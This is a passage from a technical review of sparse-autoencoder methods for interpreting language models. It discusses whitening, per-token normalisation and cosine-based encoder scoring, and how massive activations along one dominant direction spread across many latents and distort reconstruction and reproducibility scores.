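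Only the sparsity penalty uses whitened coordinates, and it doesn't favour weak directions either. Suppose the decoder vectors have length one in those coordinates. In the two-axis example, a typical signal on the strong axis has length 10, and whitening lightens its penalty by reducing the activation it needs from 10 to 1. A typical signal on the weak axis has length 1 and needs an activation of 1 with or without whitening, so its penalty stays the same.

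Whitening could instead help by changing which latents fire. It gives typical signals from both axes equal strength at the encoder's input, so TopK no longer excludes a latent for the weak axis merely because its signal is small.

Sarawatula and Klindt also argue that whitening makes the sparsest solution coincide with the true features. They show this in a simulation with two features in two dimensions, where whitening can make the feature directions perpendicular. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. In the three-feature plane example, the variance is already equal in every direction, so whitening would only rescale the data and the features would overlap as before.

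Gerasimov and colleagues changed which errors count by moving gradually from the ordinary loss to the whitened one. More whitening could reduce the share of latents that almost never reappeared in SAEs trained from other random starts, but it substantially lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Some of that drop is unavoidable because FVE measures errors in the original coordinates, which the SAE was no longer minimising.

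## Should an autoencoder ignore how long each activation vector is?

Dividing all activations by one constant preserves their relative lengths, so a vector five times as long as another stays five times as long. Per-token normalisation divides each token's vector by its own length, or norm, so all the vectors end up the same length.

The case for doing so starts from the dot product that decides how strongly a latent fires:

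w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x)

The cosine measures how well the input matches the latent's direction. The token's norm ‖x‖ multiplies the dot product for every latent, relevant or not. Suppose a latent has an encoder vector of length one. Token A has norm 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with that vector, and token B has norm 2 and a cosine of 0.9.

| Score | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 3.0 | 1.8 |
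| Cosine | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Norm^0.26 × cosine | 0.55 | 1.08 |

The ordinary score ranks A above B, although B is a much better match. The cosine alone ranks B first, and so does a compromise that raises the norm to the power 0.26. B ranks first for any exponent below about 0.68.

This order matters under BatchTopK, where activations on all the tokens in a batch are ranked together for the same places. If only one place is left, A gets it. Under TopK, each token has its own k places, and its norm multiplies all of its dot products equally, so without encoder biases the norm doesn't affect which latents fire.

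### Does the language model use the length?

Most modern language models normalise the residual stream before each attention block or MLP reads it. A common method is RMSNorm, which computes

√n · x/‖x‖

and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Two vectors that point the same way but differ in length look identical after this step. For tokens with extremely long vectors, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that normalisation produces nearly constant vectors and erases most of the differences between them. An SAE on the residual stream, however, receives the vectors before normalisation.

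The length still has some influence, because each block adds its output to the unnormalised vector. A longer vector therefore changes direction less through later layers. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only 6 degrees.

*Size Doesn't Matter*, a 2026 workshop paper by Silen Naihin and Lev Stambler, measured how much the direction and length of activation vectors affect the predictions of the open language model Qwen3-8B. They took 500 random pairs of tokens and swapped either the directions or the lengths of their vectors. At layer 18, swapping directions changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. But swapping directions replaces everything the vectors represent, while the two lengths may have been similar to begin with. In another test, they compared replacing the direction with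 a random one to multiplying the length by a factor between 0.5 and 5. Replacing the direction had 3.5 times the effect at layer 18, but only 2.2 times at layer 9. So the model's predictions depend mostly on direction, but length also affects them.

### Removing the length from the data

The simplest approach is to normalise the data before training. For each activation vector, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of its entries, then scale the result to unit length. They use these vectors both as the encoder's input and as the reconstruction target, so the SAE does not need the original length.

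Scaling each activation vector to length 1 also changes how much each token counts in the loss. On raw data, an error of 10% adds 1 to the squared error for a vector of length 10, but only 0.04 for a vector of length 2. After normalisation, both add 0.01. Because each vector is divided by its own length, we can't fold the divisor into the weights as we can with a constant. To get back to the original scale, we have to store each token's length and multiply the output by it.

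Other early proposals for normalised SAEs were meant to correct the L1 penalty's shrinkage and its dependence on each layer's scale, not to address competition between tokens.

Per-token normalisation doesn't prevent dead latents on its own. Gao and colleagues also needed a tied initialisation and an auxiliary loss. Most of the latents in Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK SAEs on Llama died even though each input had length one.

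### A score with an adjustable exponent

Naihin and Stambler leave the data and the reconstruction loss in their original units and change only the encoder. With x_c = x − b_dec, the score of latent i is

sᵢ = e^b ‖x_c‖^a cos(x_c, wᵢ) + b_enc,i

The exponent a controls how much the activation vector's norm affects the score. At a = 0 the score depends only on the cosine, and at a = 1 it is an ordinary dot product with a unit-length encoder vector, times a constant. Both a and b are learned, starting from a = 0 and e^b = √n, which is 64 for Qwen3-8B. The SAE then applies ReLU and BatchTopK as usual, and its decoder vectors have unit length.

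In one version all latents share a and b. In another, each latent has its own bᵢ and an exponent aᵢ = a_base + δᵢ, where a_base is common to all latents and δᵢ is a learned offset. A third version, which they call magnitude-bypass, removes the length from the encoder entirely and restores it after decoding. Its output is

x̂ = ‖x_c‖ · W_dec f / ‖W_dec f‖ + b_dec

so the latents only have to reconstruct a direction.

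The main experiment used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 65,536 latents, an average of 80 active latents per token and 500 million training tokens. All SAEs had an auxiliary loss for dead latents. The ordinary SAE and the two versions with a learned exponent had almost the same FVE, about 0.77. But accuracy in sparse probing with one latent per concept was 0.667 for the ordinary SAE, 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with separate exponents. These are averages over three random starts, and results varied far less between starts than between methods.

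The individual latents were no easier to interpret. A language model described each of 1,000 latents per SAE and then tried to predict where the latent fires. It was right at least half the time for 20.1% of the ordinary latents, 21.3% of those with a shared exponent and 19.2% of those with separate exponents.

The improvement in probing also varied greatly between tasks. The figures below come from one random start, and the row for professions is an average of three tasks.

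| Task | Ordinary | Shared exponent | Separate exponents | Magnitude-bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a text | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Programming language | 0.515 | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.784 |
| Profession in a biography | 0.613 | 0.779 | 0.795 | 0.772 |
| Product category | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.675 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| News topic | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.720 |

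Naihin and Stambler treat sentiment as an exception and suggest that length carries useful information there. However, only the version with separate exponents and magnitude-bypass did worse than the ordinary SAE, and the version with a shared exponent did slightly better. The poor result for magnitude-bypass fits their suggestion, since its latents have no access to the length.

They repeated the comparison on three sizes of Qwen3, with three dictionary sizes each and 50 million training tokens. The cosine score improved probing in all nine cases, by between 4.7 and 12.5 percentage points. The improvement was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points. On Qwen3-8B, the improvement held when they varied the average number of active latents from 10 to 160.

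In three models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, the advantage disappeared in deep layers. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Naihin and Stambler suggest that this preserves some information about length, though they acknowledge that they haven't tested this explanation. But multiplying a vector by ten multiplies both its mean and its standard deviation by ten, so LayerNorm discards overall length just as RMSNorm does.

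The runs without an auxiliary loss are more informative about feature collapse, because nearly all latents were alive in both kinds of SAE when that loss was used. On Qwen3-8B, with 16,384 latents and 50 million tokens, separate exponents reduced the share of dead latents from 61% to 41% at layer 9, from 83% to 72% at layer 18 and from 78% to 28% at layer 27. On Gemma 2 2B, a shared exponent reduced the share from 54–69% to at most 0.1%. The additional live latents seem useful. In a run with 100 million tokens, the magnitude-bypass SAE had 16,332 live latents and the ordinary SAE had 3,529. A language model rated about four fifths of each group as interpretable on a more lenient scale.

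### How normalisation itself caused collapse

Naihin and Stambler tried several simpler scores before this one, but those left most of the latents dead. All the results below come from layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. The 5-million-token runs were short, so we should compare them only with each other.

| Encoder | Training tokens | FVE | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 5M | 0.009 | 97% |
| Cosine times one learned constant | 5M | 0.449 | 76% |
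| Plain cosine, length restored after decoding | 5M | about 0.55 | 0% |
| Unit-length input, free encoder lengths | 50M | 0.297 | 93.5% |
| Shared exponent, free encoder lengths | 50M | 0.614 | 93.2% |
| Separate exponents, no common base | 50M | 0.721 | 83.4% |
| Separate exponents with a common base | 50M | 0.772 | 0.4% |

Plain cosine scoring fails because the decoder still has to produce vectors of the original length. A cosine is at most 1, so before any bias, each latent can add a vector of length at most 1. If the decoder vectors of 80 active latents are perpendicular, the output has a length of at most √80, or about 9. Even if all 80 vectors were identical, the output's length would be at most 80, while the average input at layer 27 has a length of about 407.

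According to Naihin and Stambler, this mismatch leaves latents with almost no gradient. That is true of silent latents, but a large reconstruction error gives active latents a large gradient. Perhaps the active latents all receive similar gradients. When the output is far too short, a latent can reduce the error most by turning towards whichever directions are strongest in many inputs. The active latents would then cluster around those directions and be selected on most tokens, while the others would never fire.

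Multiplying all cosines by a learned constant makes the output longer, but not by the right amount for each token. The exponent solves this by letting the activations grow with the input's length. Restoring the length after decoding also solves it, since the activations no longer have to encode the length. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising the reconstruction target too.

If encoder vectors can have any length, latents with long ones can dominate the selection, which causes another kind of collapse. Because the output is too short, training lengthens the encoder vectors of the latents that fire, so those latents are selected even more often. With a shared exponent added, more than 90% of latents still died at all three layers tested, and at layer 27 the exponent rose to 0.62. Holding the encoder vectors at unit length prevented the collapse, as did giving each latent its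 own multiplier e^bᵢ, which can offset a difference in length.

An ordinary SAE also leaves the lengths of its encoder vectors free. It had no dead latents in the main experiment, which used BatchTopK and an auxiliary loss. But in a 50-million-token run with TopK and the same auxiliary loss, 92% of its latents died. Fixing the encoder lengths reduced the dead share to 80.5%. Under AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, the same change reduced it from 92% to zero. So normalising the encoder vectors can prevent latent death, but its effect depends on the selection rule.

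Separate exponents led to collapse because they let small differences between latents grow quickly. For an input of length 407, raising aᵢ from 0 to 0.1 multiplies a latent's score by about 1.8. Latents that happened to fire more often early in training gained larger exponents and displaced others. About 43,000 of the 65,536 latents died within 500 training steps. With a common base, all the scores first grow together to roughly the right scale, and the offsets separate later. At layer 18, where vectors are only about a quarter as long, latents with separate exponents survived without a common base.

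The starting scale can also kill latents. In an early layer of Mistral-7B, the average vector has a length of only 6.3, while the default scale for its 4,096 dimensions is 64. With that default, all latents died in a short run. Naihin and Stambler fixed this by starting e^b at the average vector length, but the same choice made results worse at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. They think training at that layer learns a useful exponent only if the scale starts too small.

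### Missing features or misfiring latents?

The improvement in probing could mean that the cosine SAE learned features that the ordinary SAE missed. To test this, Naihin and Stambler paired latents from the two dictionaries, counting two as a match if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the ordinary SAE, 8,661 latents had a match and 55,789 did not.

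When the probe could use only matched latents, the cosine SAE's advantage shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Naihin and Stambler conclude that about 87% of the improvement comes from features the ordinary SAE never learned. In the ordinary SAE, 86% of the unmatched latents' activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with 57% in the cosine SAE. The tokens that activated the ordinary SAE's unmatched latents had an average norm of 9,689, 48 times the overall average. Naihin and Stambler therefore describe most of the ordinary SAE's latents as detecting length instead of content.

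Another of their experiments makes this conclusion doubtful. They trained an ordinary SAE and a cosine SAE on 50 million tokens, then swapped the scoring rules without changing any of the learned weights:

| Trained with | Read with | FVE | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Dot product | 0.709 | 0.694 |
| Dot product | Cosine score | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Cosine score | Cosine score | 0.707 | 0.766 |
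| Cosine score | Dot product | 0.612 | 0.698 |

Changing the rule after training made the ordinary SAE almost as good at probing as the cosine SAE, and the reverse change removed the cosine SAE's advantage. The ordinary SAE's dictionary must therefore already have contained most of the directions the probe needed. But the change made its reconstructions worse, because its decoder was trained with different activations, so the result is not a usable SAE.

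The language task supports the same conclusion. The ordinary SAE's best latent had an accuracy of only 0.644 on that task. Yet when Naihin and Stambler looked for latents that respond to French text and to Python code, they found clean ones for each in both dictionaries.

A content latent could look like a length detector if it misfires on tokens with extremely long vectors. Suppose a latent needs a cosine of 0.48 to pass a fixed threshold when a token's vector is of average length. If the vector is 48 times as long, the latent needs a cosine of only 0.01. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude, so about a quarter of all latents would fire on that token by chance. If a probe averages activations over a whole text, one such token could dominate the average for a latent that is accurate on every other token.

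The evaluation probably used a fixed threshold. The post that introduced *BatchTopK* recommends using one after training, so that a token's activations don't depend on the rest of the batch. In another test, Naihin and Stambler applied the cosine score to an ordinary SAE and its L0 rose from 80 to 500, which a fixed limit of 80 active features per token would have prevented.

Misfiring could also explain why so few latents had a match. A few huge activations can determine the correlation between two latents, even if their activations are similar on all other tokens. In a separate sample of 1,000 latents, 31% had a match by decoder direction alone, compared with 13% when the activations had to match as well.

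Competition for places in the batch cannot be the whole explanation. Under AbsTopK, the length of a token's activation vector does not affect which latents it selects, except through the encoder biases. With unit-length encoder vectors, the dot-product SAE scored 0.668 in probing and the cosine SAE scored 0.827, and few latents were dead in either. The sizes of the latent activations must therefore matter, as well as which latents are selected.

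Naihin and Stambler also ruled out the idea that long vectors merely have too much influence on training. They divided each token's loss by the length of its activation vector, or by the square of that length. This raised the ordinary SAE's probing accuracy from 0.530 to at most 0.536, compared with 0.648 for the cosine SAE.

Switching off the 500 latents that the probe ranked highest for a concept had a similar intended effect in both SAEs (0.44 for the ordinary SAE and 0.37 for the cosine SAE), but the cosine SAE had much smaller side effects on other concepts (0.017, compared with 0.30). This is good evidence that the cosine SAE's activations are more useful for choosing latents. The ordinary SAE may still contain the right latents, since misfiring latents could have led the probe to choose the wrong ones to switch off.

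The learned exponent also doesn't prove that length is useless. The shared exponent settled at 0.26 and no separate exponent rose above 0.5, but all of them started at zero. At layer 27, the average separate exponent rose with training, from 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. A run that started at a = 1 would be a fairer test, but Naihin and Stambler leave a comparison of starting values to future work.

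The improvement also doesn't fit the argument about what the model reads. For each decoder direction, they checked whether the cosine or the dot product better predicted how much removing that direction would change the model's output. At layer 9, the dot product was the better predictor for most directions, yet a cosine SAE trained on 50 million tokens beat an ordinary one trained on 500 million by 17 points. The lead was only 9 points at layer 27, where the cosine was usually the better predictor.

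### Results that do not fit together

On the three quarters of tokens with shorter vectors, the ordinary SAE and the cosine SAEs had nearly the same FVE. On the quarter with the longest vectors, the ordinary SAE had an FVE of −184 and its outputs were 9.5 times as long as its inputs, while the versions with a learned exponent had FVEs of 0.33 and 0.25. The ordinary SAE's FVE on this quarter contradicts its overall FVE of 0.77.

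Naihin and Stambler answer that the FVE for a quarter of the tokens uses the variance within that quarter, which is small. We can calculate how small it would have to be to give an FVE of −184. Let V be the variance over all tokens. An overall FVE of 0.77 means the average squared error is 0.23V. Even if all of this error fell on the quarter with the longest vectors, the average there would be 0.23V/0.25, or 0.92V. An FVE of −184 means the squared error is 185 times the variance within the quarter, so that variance could be at most 0.92V/185, or about 0.005V.

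This is possible only if the vectors in the longest quarter are nearly identical, and so have nearly the same length. Let that length be L. V can't exceed L², because no quarter has longer vectors, so the average squared error in this quarter is at most 0.92L². But an output 9.5 times as long as its input differs from it by at least 8.5L, for a squared error of at least about 72L². The overall and quarter-by-quarter results can't both come from the same SAE on the same tokens under the same settings.

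One possible explanation is that the experimenters left a few tokens with extremely long vectors out of training and the overall score, but included them in the test by quarters. The ordinary SAE then could not have learned to reconstruct those tokens. The experimenters may also have computed FVE in different ways. They report an FVE of about 0.72 in one place and at least 0.97 in another for what appear to be the same runs, with identical probing scores. The choice of tokens could matter a great deal, since Delisle and Tan show that massive activations can dominate FVE and hide errors elsewhere.

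An independently trained SAE with the same recipe had a probing accuracy of about 0.68 at layer 18 and an FVE of −136 on the longest quarter, so the ordinary SAE's results weren't simply due to a bad training run. A flaw in the recipe or the evaluation could still have affected both SAEs.

The baseline also varied more than expected. In three experiments with the same stated settings and 50 million tokens, the ordinary SAE scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in probing. The cosine SAE beat it each time, by between 7 and 12 points. But two of these ordinary SAEs scored higher than the one in the main experiment, which was trained on ten times as much data. An ordinary SAE with TopK also reached 0.731, although 92% of its latents were dead. The main experiment's 14.6-point improvement may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

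The main experiment also omits an obvious comparison with the setup Gao and colleagues use, which has an ordinary encoder, unit-length inputs and unit-length reconstruction targets. The closest variant normalised the inputs, left the encoder lengths free and restored the inputs' original lengths after decoding. Only 0.3% of its latents died at layer 27, but Naihin and Stambler give no probing result for it. Without one, we can't tell whether the new score is better than the older, simpler normalisation.

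No other group appears to have published a replication. Naihin and Stambler have released their code and the SAEs from the main experiment, so other researchers could check the contradictory results without training their own SAEs. They could remove the tokens with extremely long vectors from the evaluation and repeat the probing tests. If the ordinary SAE then caught up, its problem would be misfiring on those tokens rather than a lack of features.

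## What happens when one direction carries nearly all the variance?

The extremely long vectors that complicate the results for cosine scoring are common in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced them to a few very large values, which they named massive activations. They count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the layer's roughly 40,000 values for a short text were massive. These massive activations were always in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, only the first token has them.

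These values hardly depend on the text. Replacing the four values with their averages did not worsen LLaMA2-7B's text predictions, but setting the values to zero made its predictions useless. Later attention blocks direct much of their attention to the tokens with massive activations, which lets a block add almost nothing when no update is needed.

A block of neurons in an early layer produces the massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate of that block's input controls whether they appear (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*). Once they appear, the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across different texts and through the middle layers (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, 2026).

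### From a few long vectors to one dominant direction

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which centred data varies most, and w₁ is its share of the total variance. Because the long vectors all point the same way, a few of them are enough to make w₁ very large. If a share p of tokens has a component of size a along one direction and the other tokens have none, the variance along that direction is

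p(1 − p)a²

In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very long vectors. With a = 3,000, the variance along their direction is about 124,000. If the variances in all other directions add up to 4,000, w₁ is 97%, close to what Delisle and Tan measured for GPT-2. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, w₁ was between 70% and 99.9%.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for uncentred activations. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. One direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, and for more if the other vectors partly align with the first. In a text of 100 tokens whose first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is 99%. When the researchers removed the contribution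 of the first layer's neurons to the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's vector stayed at an ordinary length and no direction dominated to this degree.

Subtracting the mean removes the constant offset that kills latents on AlphaFold3, because that offset is present on every token. It has little effect on massive activations, which occur on only a small fraction of tokens. In the GPT-2 example, the mean along the dominant direction is only 0.014 × 3,000 = 42, so the long vectors still have a component of 2,958 after centring. This is why GPT-2 can have almost no dead latents in the experiments of Simon and colleagues and still be one of the models most affected by massive activations.

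### Why TopK spreads PC1 over many latents

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with four latents per dimension and k = 64. The inputs were centred, the decoder vectors had unit length, and the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder. Between 38 and 106 latents in each SAE still tiled PC1, jointly reconstructing it.

TopK allows this because it limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations. In the plane example, two latents 60 degrees to either side of g₁ rebuilt it exactly but needed twice the total activation of a single latent, which an L1 penalty would discourage and TopK does not. For a pair at an angle θ to either side of PC1 and a signal of strength a, each latent supplies half of a total activation of

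a / cos θ

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the pair can tilt away from the dominant direction in infinitely many ways. If the pairs in two SAEs tilt in perpendicular directions, the cosine between a tile from the first and a tile from the second is cos² 60°, or 0.25, far below the 0.7 needed for a match between two runs.

This shows that tiling carries no penalty under TopK, but not why training produces it. A likely reason is how TopK selects latents at initialisation. A random unit vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has a cosine with PC1 of about 0.036 in magnitude. On a token whose PC1 component is 3,000, that component contributes about 108 to a latent's dot product, far more than the rest of the vector does. TopK therefore selects the 64 latents most aligned with PC1, and these reconstruct about half of the PC1 component before any training. Gradient descent only has to strengthen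 them and make their components orthogonal to PC1 cancel.

The number of tiles on GPT-2 roughly fits this account. There were 35 tiles with 32 active latents and typically 65 with 64, and halving or doubling the dictionary size hardly changed the latter count. But 128 active latents gave only about 70 tiles, so the number of tiles doesn't simply follow the number of active latents.

### The most important latents are the least reproducible

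To rank latents by importance, Delisle and Tan set each one to zero and measured how much worse the language model then predicted the next token. In GPT-2, removing one latent could raise perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 17%. An average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This is surprising because we would expect latents with such large effects to reappear.

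Tiles rank highly because removing one breaks the cancellation. In the 60-degree pair, removing either latent leaves a squared error of a², the same as removing both. At 80 degrees, removing one leaves an error of about 8a², while removing both leaves a². A tile can therefore look essential even when removing the whole pair would leave a smaller error than removing that tile alone.

Delisle and Tan checked whether real SAEs contain this cancellation. They took the latents most aligned with PC1, added up the squared lengths of their sideways contributions, and divided by the squared length of the sum of those contributions. The ratio was 457 on Qwen-2.5-7B, while random groups of latents had ratios just below 1. On Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is weakest, the ratio for the aligned latents was 1.9.

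The failure is confined to the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, sharing was 5.5% among the top 50 latents, 46% among the top 150 and 60% among the top 300, compared with 47% for all live latents. But researchers mostly look at the top of such a ranking, for example when choosing which latents to include in a circuit.

### What the variance explained leaves out

Massive activations also distort the usual reconstruction score. We can split an SAE's error into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. Since PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained is

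FVU = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

where FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error along it. Dropping the first term gives

FVU_content ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. For GPT-2, the factor is about 32, and an SAE that explains 99.6% of the total variance leaves 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

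The name "content" is used for convenience and doesn't imply that PC1 is useless. Replacing Qwen's PC1 component with its average raised the model's loss from 2.6 to 8.4. But the SAE needs only one number per token to represent that component, so reconstructing it well is only weak evidence that the SAE reconstructs the other 3,583 dimensions well.

Gao and colleagues had noticed an early sign of this problem. First tokens looked unusually easy to reconstruct. But at layers where their vectors were very long, replacing those vectors with the SAE's output damaged the model's predictions more than it did elsewhere.

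### Penalising activations or starting a latent on PC1

If tiling persists because TopK does not penalise the size of activations, a penalty on their sum should reduce it. Delisle and Tan added an L1 term with a coefficient of 0.3 to the TopK loss on GPT-2. Sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

In the two-latent example, the penalty favours a single latent along PC1, but in GPT-2 it raised the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 from 65 to about 1,300, and they still filled 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred in other runs, up from 3%. This agreement does not come only from PC1, because the parts of matched top-50 latents perpendicular to PC1 also became much more similar. The penalty seems to lead different SAEs to similar solutions without confining PC1 to one latent.

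In separate GPT-2 runs that limited the size of each gradient step, the same coefficient left only about 53 of 3,072 latents alive, and the SAE explained none of the variance outside PC1.

Another remedy is to start one latent's decoder vector along PC1 and let it train freely. On GPT-2, this reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%. But it made another form of collapse worse, with the number of live latents falling from 2,864 to 2,106 and the unexplained variance outside PC1 rising from 14.9% to 16.5%.

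### Taking PC1 out of the autoencoder

Delisle and Tan recommend excluding the PC1 component from the SAE's input. Let μ be the mean activation and v₁ the unit vector along PC1.

1. Compute c = v₁·(x − μ), the token's component along PC1.
2. Train the SAE on what remains, x − μ − c·v₁.
3. Add c·v₁ and μ back to the SAE's output before passing it to the language model.

They call this bypassing PC1. It raised top-50 sharing to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models in this table:

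| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top 50 shared | Top 50, bypass | All live latents shared | All live latents, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% | 68.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 58.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
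| Pythia-160M | 93% | 13.0% | 83.0% | 49.0% | 46.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 47.5% | 81.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 58.1% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% | 60.6% |

Reconstruction outside PC1 improved too, by 33.9% on Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models. The difference probably depends on how often PC1-aligned latents fire. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of an ordinary SAE's 64 active latents are aligned with PC1. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, such tokens are rare, and only one to three PC1-aligned latents are active on other tokens. In Qwen, about 27 are active even on ordinary tokens, so removing PC1 frees a large share of the 64 latents on almost every token.

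The bypass stores one extra number per token, but this explains almost none of the gain on Qwen. When Delisle and Tan reduced the SAE to 63 active latents to compensate, 99.4% of the improvement remained on Qwen, compared with 68–80% on the three other models they tested.

Bypassing PC1 also left more latents in regular use. On Qwen, the number that fired on more than about 1 token in 1,000 rose from 5,098 to 7,638, out of 14,336. On GPT-2, where nearly all latents already fired this often, the number rose from 2,962 to 3,070.

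With an existing SAE, one can leave PC1-aligned latents out of the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the live latents. The 50 most important remaining latents had sharing rates of 77.5% to 96%, about as good as with the bypass. The exclusion doesn't change the reconstruction, so tiles still take up places on tokens with massive activations.

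The new rankings also select more useful latents. In one test, the researchers chose five latents from the top 50 and changed their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed number. On Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking, but it worked 32% of the time after they excluded the PC1-aligned latents and 38% with the bypass. On GPT-2 and Qwen, the success rates also started at zero but stayed below 10%.

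Automated interpretability scores also improve with the bypass on most affected models. On Pythia-1.4B, the average score for the 100 most important latents rose from 0.55 to 0.73 (chance is 0.5), while the average for randomly chosen latents hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the score for the top latents fell from 0.84 to 0.74. Llama's tiles fire almost only on the first token, which makes them easy to describe and predict, so a high score doesn't show that they represent anything in the text.

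### Which sparsity rules produce the problem

The L1 result on GPT-2 suggests that tiling depends on whether the loss penalises the size of activations. Delisle and Tan therefore compared five ways of enforcing sparsity. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents, ranked by a slightly different procedure from before, that recur in another run.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
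|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

ReLU with an L1 penalty was the only rule that gave high sharing on every model. BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which also leave the size of activations free, did little better than TopK on most affected models.

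Gated SAEs decide whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and their usual penalty applies only to whether it fires. On GPT-2, adding a penalty that changed only the parameters for strength raised top-50 sharing from 11% to 89%. When the same penalty changed only the encoder weights used for both decisions, sharing was 10%. The size of activations therefore affects sharing, although Gated SAEs also gave high sharing on some models without the extra penalty. They were also sensitive to tuning. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the usual penalty's coefficient from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%.

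### What normalisation does to the dominant direction

Dividing all activations by one constant cannot reduce the first principal component's (PC1's) share of the variance, because it scales every direction equally. Experiments with crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for two sets of activations, are consistent with this. Giving each set its own scale left top-50 sharing at 2–3%, while bypassing PC1 in both sets raised it to 83–93%.

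Dividing each token's vector by its own length weakens PC1. In the GPT-2 example, a vector of length 3,000 shrinks to length 1, like every other vector. Since only 1.4% of tokens lie along PC1, that direction then holds only about 1.4% of the variance. Delisle and Tan evaluated OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which use this kind of normalisation after subtracting the mean of each vector's entries. For the same dictionary, the fraction of variance left unexplained outside PC1 was 1.03 times the overall fraction on the normalised activations, but 10.9 times on the original scale.

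Training their own SAEs on normalised activations did not improve reconstruction outside PC1. After they restored the original scale, the error was about the same as without normalisation on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and almost 50% higher on Qwen. Whitening lowered Qwen's error outside PC1 slightly more than the bypass did, but it more than doubled the total error. These tests measured reconstruction, not sharing, so they don't show whether per-token normalisation prevents tiling.

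Other released SAEs avoid a misleading score by leaving tokens out. Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope without the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and its median ratio was close to 1. The median ratio for its successor, Gemma Scope 2, was 2.1. Qwen Scope's makers removed extremely long vectors from training. Its ratio was 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 after Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the longest vectors.

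An SAE trained without long vectors can fail badly when it encounters them. When Delisle and Tan removed long vectors from the training data for Qwen-2.5-7B and then tested on all tokens, the squared error outside PC1 was 253 times the variance there. This makes it more plausible that a similar mismatch produced the FVE of −184 that Naihin and Stambler reported for long vectors in Qwen3-8B.

Leaving out only the first token is enough for some models. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% on GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% on Qwen-2.5-7B, where other tokens also have massive activations.

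### Where the problem is weak, and what remains

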